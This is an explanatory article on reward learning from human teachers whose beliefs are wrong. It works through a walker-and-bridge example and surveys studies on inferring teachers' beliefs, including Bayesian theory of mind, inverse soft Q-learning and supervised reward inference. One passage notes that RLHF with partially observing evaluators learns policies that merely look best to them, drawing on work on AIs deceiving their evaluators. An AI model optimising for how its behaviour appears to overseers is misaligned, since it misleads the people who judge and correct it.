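# Learning rewards from people whose beliefs about the world are wrong

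## How a machine learns goals from a person, and where the person's beliefs enter

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what a person wants from evidence the person provides, so that a machine can pursue it. The evidence may be the person's own behavior or their judgments of what the machine did. Engineers turned to these methods because few goals are easy to write down exactly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Most people can tell when either has gone well, but it is hard to write a formula that uses a robot's sensor readings to give a high score to exactly those cases.

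The *teacher* is the person who supplies evidence about a goal, and is called a *demonstrator* when acting and an *evaluator* when judging. The *learner* is the AI system that infers a goal from this evidence and then acts on it. People's actions depend on both what they want and what they believe, so actions alone do not reveal goals. Someone who walks past an open shop may dislike it or may think it is closed. Most reward-learning methods avoid this difficulty by assuming that the teacher knows how the world works and saw what happened. When this assumption is false, the learner can infer the wrong goal no matter how much evidence the teacher gives.

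### States, actions and rewards

A walker goes home every evening from a station across the river. She can get home in 2 minutes by a footbridge or in 6 by the road.

The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here mostly the walker's position. Her *actions* are the things she can do there, such as turning towards the bridge or the road. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that an action in one state leads to each possible next state; if the bridge is open, walking across it leads to the far bank with probability 1. A *reward function* gives each state or step a score. For a walker who cares only about time, that score is minus one for every minute. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards, so the bridge has a return of −2 and the road −6. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the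 probability of taking each action.

Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines the return as $G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)$, where $R$ is the reward function and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. On a short walk, $\gamma$ can be 1.

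### Learning from conduct and learning from verdicts

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for a policy with a high expected return. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of the problem in control theory in 1964, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought it into machine learning in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, describes an early success with taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, where a learned reward function correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in held-out test data.

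Route choice has remained a popular application. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 110 million trips over a road network with about 200 million states. They counted a recommended route as correct only if it exactly matched the route the person took. By that measure, accuracy was 15.9% higher for driving and 24.1% higher for mopeds and other two-wheelers than with a baseline that used travel times and hand-tuned penalties.

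IRL needs a teacher who can perform the task. Most people can't steer a robot with many joints and a very non-human body, but they can see whether it moves well. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) needs only that judgement. In Christiano and colleagues' version, three processes run at the same time. The policy produces trajectories. A person compares pairs of one- to two-second clips from these trajectories and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network learns to estimate rewards that predict the person's picks, and the policy trains to score well on those estimates. Between half an hour and five hours of human time was enough for most of the tasks, which included Atari games and simulated robots. Developers have since used RLHF and its variants to tune language models, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

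### The Boltzmann-rational teacher

Both methods need a rule that connects what the teacher wants to what the teacher does. Nobody chooses perfectly, so a rule on which people always take the best option would break down at the first slip. The usual choice is the *Boltzmann-rational* model: better options are more likely, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. For an action $a$ in a state $s$,

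$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the return the teacher can expect after taking $a$ in $s$. The number $\beta$, the inverse temperature, sets how reliably the teacher picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the best option wins every time. For an evaluator who compares two trajectories $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, the same idea gives

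$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, G(\xi_1))}{\exp(\beta\, G(\xi_1)) + \exp(\beta\, G(\xi_2))} = \sigma\big(\beta\,[G(\xi_1) - G(\xi_2)]\big),$$

with $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Only the difference between the two returns matters.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many other kinds of evidence can be modelled in the same way, including spoken instructions, physical corrections and turning the machine off. In each case the learner considers what else the person could have done, then uses Bayes' rule to weight each reward function by the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions an alternative, random-utility models, which are common in marketing research and assume that people pick the best option after random disturbances to each option's value. It also calls for richer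 models of bounded rationality.

The teacher's beliefs enter through $Q$, which is an expectation over what will happen next and so depends on the dynamics. The walker uses the dynamics she believes in. The standard learner computes $Q$ with the dynamics it takes to be true, and so assumes that she believes in the same ones. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. Rawat and Rust consider it strong and possibly dubious, and point out that IRL methods that never write down any dynamics still make it implicitly. The comparison formula contains no forecast, but it does assume that the evaluator knows what $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ were.

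### Three things a teacher can get wrong

A *belief mismatch* is any difference between what the teacher and the learner believe about the world. The kind of teaching that suffers depends on what the teacher is wrong about.

A teacher may have a *wrong dynamics model*, meaning wrong beliefs about what actions will lead to. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) mention drivers who skid on icy roads and players who hit a tennis ball into the net. They also cite a classic finding that people ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how a projectile will move. Experts can make such errors too. Rawat and Rust report work on professional tennis servers that traces suboptimal play to distorted beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning. These errors can make demonstrations misleading, because a demonstrator chooses each action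 by predicting its effects. Even one who plans well may still choose poor actions if the predictions are wrong. An evaluator who watches two finished trajectories doesn't need to predict anything, unless the clips stop before the outcome.

*Misperception* is a mistake about the state of the world or about what the learner did. It does most damage to judgements, because evaluators score what they believe happened. For example, a user may give a language model a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web pages it read or the programs it ran. Demonstrators misperceive things too. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in the flashy packet and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, fuller packet will conclude that this person likes flashy packaging, high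 prices and fewer peanuts. In the paper's simulations, most such errors were harmless, with a median loss of zero in every class tested, but in the worst cases the robot moved towards inferring the opposite of the true reward.

A teacher can also misjudge what the learner can do, what it already knows, or what it is about to do. These mistakes undermine teaching that the teacher adapts to the learner. Suppose the walker wants to show a delivery robot the way and wrongly thinks it cannot manage the steps up to the bridge. She will lead it round by the road, and the route will not reveal her reason. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot relative to how well they expected it to do, so a teacher who overrates the robot will punish it for doing reasonably well. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) adds that teachers do not know the learner's starting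 beliefs or which features of the world it can represent.

There is still little evidence on how common such misjudgements are. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) examines 20 papers on people teaching robots, but does not present them as a systematic sample. In some of the experiments, the robot was not learning, but its scripted movements and glances persuaded people that it was. They exaggerated their demonstrations and changed their timing to suit it.

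### The walker and the bridge

Suppose an old notice has left the walker 90% sure that the bridge is closed. If it is, trying it costs her 10 minutes: two out, two back, and six by the road. By her lights the bridge has an expected cost of

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 2 = 9.2 \text{ minutes},$$

against 6 for the road. With value equal to minus minutes and $\beta = 1$, she takes the road with probability $1/(1+e^{-3.2})$, or about 0.96. This is sensible conduct, given what she believes. But the bridge is open.

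Now let a learner watch her. It knows that the bridge is open and assumes that she knows it too. If she cared only about time, the learner would expect her on the road on fewer than 2% of evenings, since $1/(1+e^{4})$ is about 0.018. It sees her there on 96%. The dynamics are fixed in its model and so is $\beta$, which leaves only the reward to adjust. Let $b$ be an extra reward, positive or negative, for crossing the bridge. To reproduce her behaviour the learner needs the road to beat the bridge by 3.2:

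$$-6 - (-2 + b) = 3.2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = -7.2.$$

The learner infers that she dislikes the bridge as much as 7.2 extra minutes of walking. When it plans her route home, it counts an open bridge as 9.2 minutes and sends her by the road. This wastes 4 minutes a night, because she only wants to get home quickly. If the learner applies the dislike to bridges in general, it will avoid any bridge that saves her less than 7.2 minutes.

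The more confident she is that the bridge is closed, the larger the learner's error. If she believes this with probability $q$, the learner infers a dislike of $8q$ minutes. When $q$ is below 0.5, the learner still calculates that the bridge is the better route, so the mistake does her no harm on this walk, though it could on another where crossing saves less time.

Her mistake could also be classed as misperception, since a closed bridge is a fact about the present state, but the arithmetic would be the same. It affects her choice because she has to forecast the crossing. If she sees complete recordings of a 2-minute crossing and the 6-minute road, and trusts what she sees, she will prefer the crossing with probability 0.98. If both recordings stop at the first step, she must fill in the rest from belief, which brings back the 9.2 minutes and the appearance of a dislike she doesn't have.

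A learner given information about the notice would get the right answer from the same walks. Without that information, it cannot tell a walker who doubts the bridge from one who dislikes it, because the two behave identically. There are proofs that behaviour alone cannot settle such cases in general.

Barnes and colleagues found the reverse of the walking example in Nottingham. Their map marked a road as private property because it had a gate, but the gate is never closed, and drivers went through it. The learner explained this by assigning a large positive reward to the gated stretch. Because the drivers were right and the learner's map was wrong, the reward cancelled the map's error and produced better routes. In both examples, the learner used the reward function to account for a disagreement about the facts. Whether that helps or harms depends on who was mistaken, which the learner cannot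 tell from the fit because it is equally good either way.

### Noise averages out and false belief does not

Boltzmann rationality allows for random mistakes, and more data averages them out. When walkers share a false belief, more data instead makes the learner surer of a preference that none of them has. Suppose many walkers know that the bridge is open, care only about time, and sometimes take the road by mistake. From a hundred walks, the learner estimates a dislike of the bridge near zero, with a standard error of about 0.75 minutes; from ten thousand, the standard error is under 0.08. If the walkers still care only about time but have all read the old notice, the learner estimates a dislike of 7.2 minutes, give or take 0.5 after a hundred walks and 0.05 after ten thousand.

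The same holds for comparisons. Lang and colleagues restate a result by Joar Skalse and co-workers that if evaluators see everything and choose by the Boltzmann formula, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every trajectory up to one added constant, which doesn't affect the best policy. Each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in returns, so the noise in evaluators' choices reveals how large the differences are. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, which pulls every probability towards one half by a known amount but doesn't change the order of the options. A false belief, however, can reverse the order. When evaluators see only part of what happened, RLHF with unlimited data learns a policy that looks best to them. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) make the general point in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that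 if the Boltzmann model cannot explain what people do even when the reward is known, then using it to infer the reward from their behaviour cannot recover the right one.

People do correct their beliefs. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models someone who is still learning which choices are rewarding, and assumes that the total error in that person's estimates grows more slowly than time, so that the average error approaches zero. The walker might fit this description, since she tries the bridge about once in 26 trips and her first crossing will correct her belief. If that happens on the 26th evening, a learner that pools her first hundred walks still infers a dislike of about 3 minutes, but this figure shrinks as later walks are added. However, her belief keeps her away from the one place where she could correct it. A walker who chose more carefully, with $\beta = 2$,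 would try the bridge only about once in 600 trips.

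## Inferring a demonstrator's mistaken beliefs from their actions, 2009 to 2025

Instead of assuming that a demonstrator's beliefs are correct, a learner can treat them as a second unknown and infer them together with the reward. For the walker, the unknowns are $q$, her confidence that the bridge is closed, and $d$, a dislike of going that way, measured in minutes and felt whether or not she gets across. Her habit of taking the road on 96% of evenings fits every pair for which

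$$8q + d = 7.2.$$

Pure doubt ($q = 0.9$), pure dislike ($d = 7.2$) and every mixture along the line between them fit the demonstrator's actions equally well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that this kind of ambiguity is general, so a method that infers beliefs needs more information to separate them from wants. Researchers have taken this information from what the demonstrator could see, tasks whose rewards the researchers already knew, prior assumptions about how accurate people's beliefs are, and collections of behaviour with known goals.

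### A student looks for lunch

Cognitive scientists built the earliest of these methods to explain how people read one another's motives. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) modelled an observer who assumes that other people plan sensibly and infers their goals from their actions. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), by the same three researchers, added beliefs to the model. It opens with the example of Harold, who crosses the campus one Sunday to a library that turns out to be locked. He probably wants a book and wrongly thinks that the library is open. But he may be almost certain that it is closed and need the book badly enough to try anyway. If he is carrying a book due back the next day, he may know that the library is closed and be heading for the night drop box.

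The model treats Harold as solving a partially observable Markov decision process, which is a Markov decision process whose state the agent cannot fully see. He holds a probability $b(y)$ for each way $y$ the world might be. When he stands at $x_t$ and sees $o_t$, he updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$b_t(y) \propto P(o_t \mid x_t, y)\, b_{t-1}(y).$$

He then chooses an action by the Boltzmann formula, with values that depend on his current belief. The observer runs this model for many combinations of initial belief $b_0$ and reward $R$, and weights each combination by how well it predicts the path he took:

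$$P(b_0, R \mid \text{path}) \propto P(\text{path} \mid b_0, R)\, P(b_0, R).$$

In the main experiment, a hungry student leaves his office to find one of three food trucks, which serve Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food. The campus has only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near one, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats Korean food. People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find it behind the building, although the Mexican truck never appears. By walking on, he showed that he hoped for something better than Korean food and thought it likely enough to be worth the walk, and by turning back he showed that it wasn't Lebanese food.

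His change of direction lets the observer separate his beliefs from his desires. His tastes stay the same throughout the walk, but his beliefs change at a moment the observer can identify, because the observer knows what he can see. The walker's choice at the station provides no such evidence. If she made a detour to look at the bridge and then crossed it, she would reveal that doubt had been keeping her away.

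*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) compared the model with the judgements of 16 participants. The animated walks differed in the layout of the buildings, the student's starting point and path, and whether there was a second truck. After each walk, participants rated how much he liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the far spot. The analysis covered 73 walks and left out five that no combination of belief and desire could justify. The table gives the correlations between participants' average ratings and the predictions of four models.

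| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Cues from the student's motion only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A model that assumes people have no false beliefs also predicts the desire ratings less well, which matters because a reward learner acts on desires. The motion-cue model matches the belief ratings almost as well as the full model, but it needed ten weights fitted to the ratings, and its predictions fall into two clumps. In a second experiment, participants could not see the food carts and had to infer each cart's location from the path. The full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with their answers, compared with 0.61 for the motion-cue model with 48 fitted weights. Inferring the carts' locations resembles the Nottingham gate example, where drivers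 knew something that the map did not show.

The 73 walks provide less evidence than 73 distinct cases would, because they fall into seven types, such as "checks the far spot and comes back", and desire ratings hardly varied within a type. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the full model's predictions for individual walks barely correlated with the desire ratings. More importantly for reward learning, the student was a figure on a screen and had no real beliefs, so the experiment can show that people's explanations of behaviour are similar to the model's but not that they are right.

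### Ignorance and temptation

The food-truck student updates his beliefs correctly and sticks to his plans. Real people do neither reliably, and some planning failures look like false beliefs. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for both false beliefs and planning failures. They modeled planning failures as hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form divides the value of a reward $t$ days away by $1 + t$. Under this rule, a person prefers \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow, which is worth only \$55 to them now, but prefers \$110 in 31 days (worth \$3.44) to \$100 in 30 days (worth \$3.23). When the thirtieth day comes, the person changes their mind and takes the \$100. A *naive* agent doesn't foresee such reversals, while a *sophisticated* agent does and avoids places where it would give in to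 temptation.

The learner models a demonstrator by their initial beliefs, utilities, type (naive, sophisticated or non-discounting), strength of discounting and the amount of noise in their choices. It puts a uniform prior on each, divides the continuous quantities into a grid, and calculates the posterior probability of every combination.

In one example, someone walks to a vegetarian café by a long route past a closed noodle shop instead of a shorter route past a doughnut shop. They may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or they may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The posterior keeps both explanations and captures how belief and preference depend on each other. The walk suggests a strong liking for noodles if the person was confident that the noodle shop was open, but it isn't evidence either way if they thought it was closed.

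Evans and colleagues asked 71 people, who did not know whether the agent's beliefs were accurate, to explain this path or a similar one on which the agent heads for the café but stops for a doughnut. For both paths, the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the learner rated highest, with false belief and simple preference above temptation. Temptation fits only a narrow range of utilities, because the café must be better than the doughnuts, but not by so much that the agent could have walked past them. In a different experiment, 120 participants who knew that the agent was well informed and had already watched two trips to the café favoured temptation.

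Another 50 people saw an agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once, and 54% thought that the agent preferred the café, close to the learner's probability of 0.59. The margin of error was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. Even that would count against the rule that people like best what they choose most often, which a learner with no allowance for temptation would follow here. As in the food-truck experiments, success meant matching human opinion, and Evans and colleagues called finding a better standard a priority. Their learner can also account only for the failings that its designers have listed, so it would attribute behaviour caused by any other failing to discounting, ignorance or noise.

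### Beliefs about what actions do

Someone who is wrong about whether a shop is open or a truck is parked in a spot is mistaken about the state of the world. People can be wrong about the dynamics, meaning the effects of actions, in many more ways. The far parking spot could hold one of two trucks or nothing, whereas someone who uses four buttons to move a cursor around a grid of 49 squares has a belief about what each button does in each square, and describing those beliefs takes 196 probability distributions.

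Golub, Chase and Yu (2013) worked on a version of this problem in brain-machine interfaces, which let a person or animal control a device through recorded brain activity. Feedback on the device's movement reaches the user after a delay, so the user must rely on an internal model of how the device responds. According to Reddy and colleagues, the method estimates this internal model from demonstrations of control, and requires linear device dynamics with Gaussian noise and a quadratic reward, which penalises the square of an error.

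Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, did not assume a known reward. Their general formulation has three unknowns: the reward $R$, the real dynamics $P$ and the dynamics $P_A$ that the demonstrator believes in. The probability of a recorded trajectory is

$$P(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

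The demonstrator's policy $\pi$ depends on $R$ and $P_A$, while what happens next depends on $P$. The learner adjusts its estimates by gradient ascent to maximize the probability of the recordings.

Herman and colleagues aimed to learn more from few demonstrations. A driver who always slows down before a certain bend gives some evidence that it is slippery, even if no recording contains a skid. Their method learned more accurate rewards and dynamics than earlier methods on an artificial decision problem and on a task that transferred what the learner knew to a new setting. But Reddy and colleagues point out that the algorithm and experiments set $P_A$ equal to $P$, despite the separate symbols. If the driver is wrong about the bend, the learner may therefore conclude that a safe road is dangerous.

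### Inverse soft Q-learning

Reddy and colleagues allow the demonstrator to be wrong about what an action will do. The learner then needs to know what the demonstrator expected, but a recording shows only what happened after each action. The learner can infer the expectation only from the action the demonstrator chose.

The *soft Bellman equation* provides that route. It gives the value of an action to someone who plans ahead and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$:

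$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a).$$

An action is worth the reward expected at the next step plus the discounted value $V$ of the state it leads to. The expectation uses $T$, the dynamics the demonstrator believes in. $V$ is a softened maximum over the options in a state. If one option is far better than the rest, $V$ is close to that option's value, but two options worth 2 each give a $V$ of about 2.7.

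Now suppose that the learner has demonstrations of $n$ tasks and knows the reward function $R_i$ of each. It fits a separate value function $Q_i$ for every task, with parameters $\theta_i$, and a single model $T_\phi$ of the demonstrator's beliefs, with parameters $\phi$. The error in the soft Bellman equation is

$$\delta_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T_\phi(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big],$$

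and the learner solves

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{(s,a) \in D_i} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a \mid s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta_i(s,a) = 0 \;\text{ for all } i, s, a,$$

where $D_i$ contains the recorded states and actions for task $i$, and $\pi_{\theta_i}$ is the Boltzmann policy for $Q_i$. The sum is small when the value functions make the recorded actions likely. By itself it would place no limit on beliefs, because $\phi$ doesn't appear in it. The constraint is what brings them in, since it requires each $Q_i$ to be the value function of someone who has the reward $R_i$ and plans with the dynamics $T_\phi$.

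Exact constraints are hard to enforce with neural networks, so the method uses a penalty. It adds $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\sum \delta_i(s,a)^2$ to the quantity being minimised, where $\rho$ sets the weight on violations of the Bellman equation, and adjusts all the parameters without constraints. When there are infinitely many states, the method checks the equation only at a sample of them, drawn from random behaviour in the real environment. It also assumes that the demonstrator expects a single next state after each action, which reduces the expectation over next states to one term.

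Once the learner has $T_\phi$, it runs ordinary IRL on demonstrations of tasks with unknown rewards, but calculates the demonstrator's values with $T_\phi$ instead of the real dynamics. Suppose the learner is given that on weekday evenings the walker cares only about time. Then $d = 0$, and her 96% preference for the road gives $q = 0.9$. On Saturdays, when her aims are unknown, she takes the road 98.5% of the time, so its value to her must exceed the bridge's by 4.2. Her doubt about the bridge accounts for 3.2 of this. The learner infers that the road is worth one extra minute to her on Saturdays, perhaps because of its shops. A learner that assumed she knew the bridge was open would infer 8.2 minutes.

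The calculation relies on her having the same beliefs on Saturday as on Friday. Reddy and colleagues make the same assumption, and defend it for people who have practised with a system and still find it unintuitive. Their algorithm could in principle run without known rewards, but they found that leaving the rewards unknown usually makes the person's beliefs too difficult to learn.

### Why one task is not enough

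Known rewards are little help if they all come from one task. Imagine that the only task is to reach a certain square on a grid. A user two squares below it presses "left" because she thinks that "left" moves the cursor up. The fitted model could attribute that belief to her. It could also attribute to her the belief that "left" jumps straight to the target, which explains the press even better, since a button that wins at once is worth more than one that only gets closer. The same explanation is available in every other square. The fitted model can therefore predict the best possible next state every time, without capturing anything about how she thinks the buttons work. (If it made all four buttons jump to the target, they would be equally good and the Boltzmann formula would predict random presses, so the best fit saves the jump for the buttons she actually used.)

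Suppose a second task has a target further up the same column, and she again presses "left" from the same square. The two tasks share one model of her beliefs, and in that model a single press cannot land on both targets with certainty. A belief that "left" moves her up one square, however, explains her behaviour in both tasks. Each further target rules out more of the possible beliefs in which "left" jumps straight to a target.

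A prior can do some of this work too. Reddy and colleagues restrict the demonstrator's beliefs to outcomes that some action could really produce:

$$T_\phi(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a'} T^{\text{real}}(s' \mid s, a')\, f_\phi(a' \mid s, a).$$

Here $f_\phi(a' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that a user who takes action $a$ in state $s$ intends the effect that $a'$ actually has. Under this prior, a user can confuse "left" with "up", but she can't expect a single action to move her across the grid.

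Both remedies worked in simulation, though not in every setting. Simulated users moved around a seven-by-seven grid with scrambled buttons, and any square could be the target. The learner estimated their beliefs more accurately as the number of tasks grew. The prior helped when the buttons had the same wrong meanings all over the grid, but had mixed effects when the confusion varied by location. In another simulation, users steered a moving point as if inertia did not exist, and the method correctly recovered this belief.

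In the reward-learning test, the simulated users were confused about the buttons in the same way everywhere on the grid. Each method was scored by the true reward collected by a policy trained on the inferred reward. Standard IRL, which assumed that the users understood their controls, failed to learn the reward, while IRL with the estimated beliefs learned it accurately. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which estimated beliefs and rewards together, beat chance but did much worse than first learning the beliefs on known tasks.

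### The Lunar Lander study

The experimenters had given those simulated users their false beliefs. To test whether the method was useful with people, Reddy and colleagues recruited 12 participants to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites defined a task with a known reward, and each player demonstrated each task five times.

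The learner could run the game's physics but had no formula for them. It therefore took 100 random settings of seven physical parameters, including engine power and game speed, and estimated how much weight each setting should have in the players' beliefs. Game speed mattered far more than the rest. The players' actions made most sense in a game slower than the real one. In a slower game, forces are weaker and the craft moves less from one moment to the next. This is consistent with the players' frequent crashes, which apparently happened because they underestimated gravity.

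The researchers used the inferred beliefs to help the players. Whenever a player pressed a key, the program calculated where the craft would have gone in the slower game, then took the real action that brought the craft closest to that position. Each player completed 45 rounds with help and 45 without, with the order balanced across players. The program's model of each player's beliefs came from earlier participants' unassisted rounds. With help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often, with $p < 0.0001$ for both. On a seven-point scale, average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "I didn't crash" rose from 1.17 to 3.00, still below the midpoint.

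This is good evidence that the fitted model is useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed what it contains. Help reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, so players could have improved because they had more time to react, and the study had no comparison group whose craft was merely slowed. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people who know the real dynamics may still plan with a simpler version because their mental capacity is limited. The study did not infer any rewards from the players, so the finding that correcting for false beliefs rescues reward learning comes only from the simulated users.

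The belief models were also small, with at most seven parameters for continuous tasks. Reddy and colleagues say that larger models would need better safeguards against false explanations than their prior and the use of several tasks provide. Seven parameters may be enough for the physics of a simple game, but they would capture little of what a patient believes about a course of treatment.

### Ratings of a misunderstood robot

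Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, studied ratings instead of demonstrations, and people's beliefs about a robot's actions instead of their own. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck on slippery hardwood, so it cleans most of the house but avoids the living room, which has a hardwood floor. An owner who doesn't know about the problem gives it a low rating. The robot could conclude that the owner dislikes thorough cleaning elsewhere, when the owner has actually misjudged what the robot can do.

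In their model, the person works out what the robot ought to do, given the person's own reward function and beliefs about the robot, and rates its behaviour by how closely it matches. For a trajectory of $n$ steps, the expected rating is

$$\gamma_{\max} \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid s_i) \right)^{1/n},$$

where $\gamma_{\max}$ is the top rating and $\pi$ is the policy the person has in mind. If the scale goes up to 10 and the person gave three successive actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the expected rating is 4.3. One baffling move spoils two good ones.

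False beliefs about the robot would not affect a rating based only on the final state of the floors. In Gong and Zhang's model, the evaluator judges decisions, so false beliefs do affect the rating. Which of these better describes real raters is an empirical question. In 2026 Shaheen, West and Zhang reported in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback* that people's feedback can reflect their beliefs about an environment's dynamics as well as what they want.

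In Gong and Zhang's method, the learner is given the robot's real dynamics and estimates the person's reward function and beliefs together. It starts with a prior over each and uses variational inference, which adjusts a simple probability distribution until it approximates the true posterior. Since neither unknown is fixed in advance, the estimates depend on the priors and on the variety of behaviour that the person rates. Gong and Zhang first tested the method on simulated raters who thought that "up" and "down" were reversed, or that all four directions were rotated. They then ran a user study with a robot that fetches coffee, and varied its appearance to give people false ideas of its abilities. The method recovered people's preferences better than IRL and other baselines. Ignoring people's false beliefs could produce inferred preferences that were the exact opposite of their true ones.

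### A prior on the expert's accuracy

How wrong should a learner expect people to be? Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this question into a single number, $\lambda$. Their learner infers the expert's reward and believed dynamics $\hat P$ together, with the prior

$$P(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(\lambda \sum \log \hat P(s' \mid s, a)\Big),$$

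where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of both and the sum runs over the transitions recorded in the data. When $\lambda$ is large, the learner assumes that the expert could have predicted what happened after each action. When it is close to zero, almost any belief is acceptable.

An experiment on a five-by-five grid shows the problem with low values of $\lambda$. The expert travelled from one corner to the opposite one, and the learner estimated the probability that each square was the goal. It gave the true goal a probability of only 0.21 with $\lambda = 0.001$, compared with 0.43 with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.41 with $\lambda = 10$. The fitted beliefs at the lowest setting also included diagonal moves, which the grid doesn't allow, and most of these pointed towards the goal. As in the single-task problem, when beliefs are free to vary, the ones that fit best are optimistic. Raising $\lambda$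 suppresses these spurious beliefs, but it also suppresses any mistaken belief the expert really holds that the recorded transitions contradict.

Wei and colleagues mainly wanted to learn from limited data without access to the real environment. With a large $\lambda$, the fitted dynamics have to be accurate where the expert has been. Everywhere else, training pushes them towards the worst case, so the learner's policy avoids places the expert never visited. Wei and colleagues tested two algorithms on three simulated robots, using ten expert trajectories for each robot and other data of varying quality. The algorithms beat the rival methods in six of nine settings, although the more exact one could be unstable in training.

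That caution makes sense when the expert is right. But if the walker never tried the bridge, a learner of this kind would have no data on it, assume the worst and keep to the road, copying her mistake. The robot benchmarks don't test this because they contain no mistaken experts, and Wei and colleagues leave the choice of priors for biased demonstrators to future work.

### Learning the link from examples

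All these methods model how a teacher's wants and beliefs produce behaviour, then invert the model. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) do not use such a model. They train a neural network to predict rewards from behaviour, using many tasks whose rewards they know. One part of the network encodes a handful of trajectories as a representation of the task. Another part takes this representation and a state, and predicts the reward in that state. The network does not represent the teacher's beliefs separately, so it does not have to disentangle them from the teacher's wants.

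They prove that, with enough data, the predicted reward converges to the average of all the rewards that could explain the behaviour, weighted by their probability. A policy that is optimal for this average has the highest expected return possible given that evidence. Suppose that 80% of the people who take the road think the bridge is closed, while the other 20% know it is open and have the 7.2-minute dislike. The two groups behave identically. The learner would predict a dislike of $0.2 \times 7.2 = 1.44$ minutes, count the bridge as 3.44 minutes and send everyone across it. This is wrong for one person in five, but no learner given only their walks could do better on average.

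The proof assumes that the network finds the best possible fit, that the labelled states cover everywhere the policy might go, and that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training data. Under these assumptions, the teacher can be wrong in any way. Schwarzer and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm, using 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states. In one experiment, the task was to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the demonstrations were gestures that only reached towards the goal. On a scale where 0 is no progress and 1 is reaching the goal, policies trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, those trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and imitation methods scored zero or less.

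Consistent errors were less harmful than noise. If an arm always reaches for the mirror image of the goal, a learner that has seen enough examples can undo the reflection and recover the goal exactly. Mostly random movements give the learner less information about the goal.

To compare direct prediction with earlier work, they used the benchmark introduced by Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. It contains an optimal demonstrator, several biased ones and a noisy version of each, all in small grids. One method in that paper also starts from known rewards, but uses them to train an artificial planner to imitate the demonstrator. It then searches for a reward that would make the planner reproduce new behaviour. Direct prediction did at least as well as this method in every condition and came close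 to the maximum possible score.

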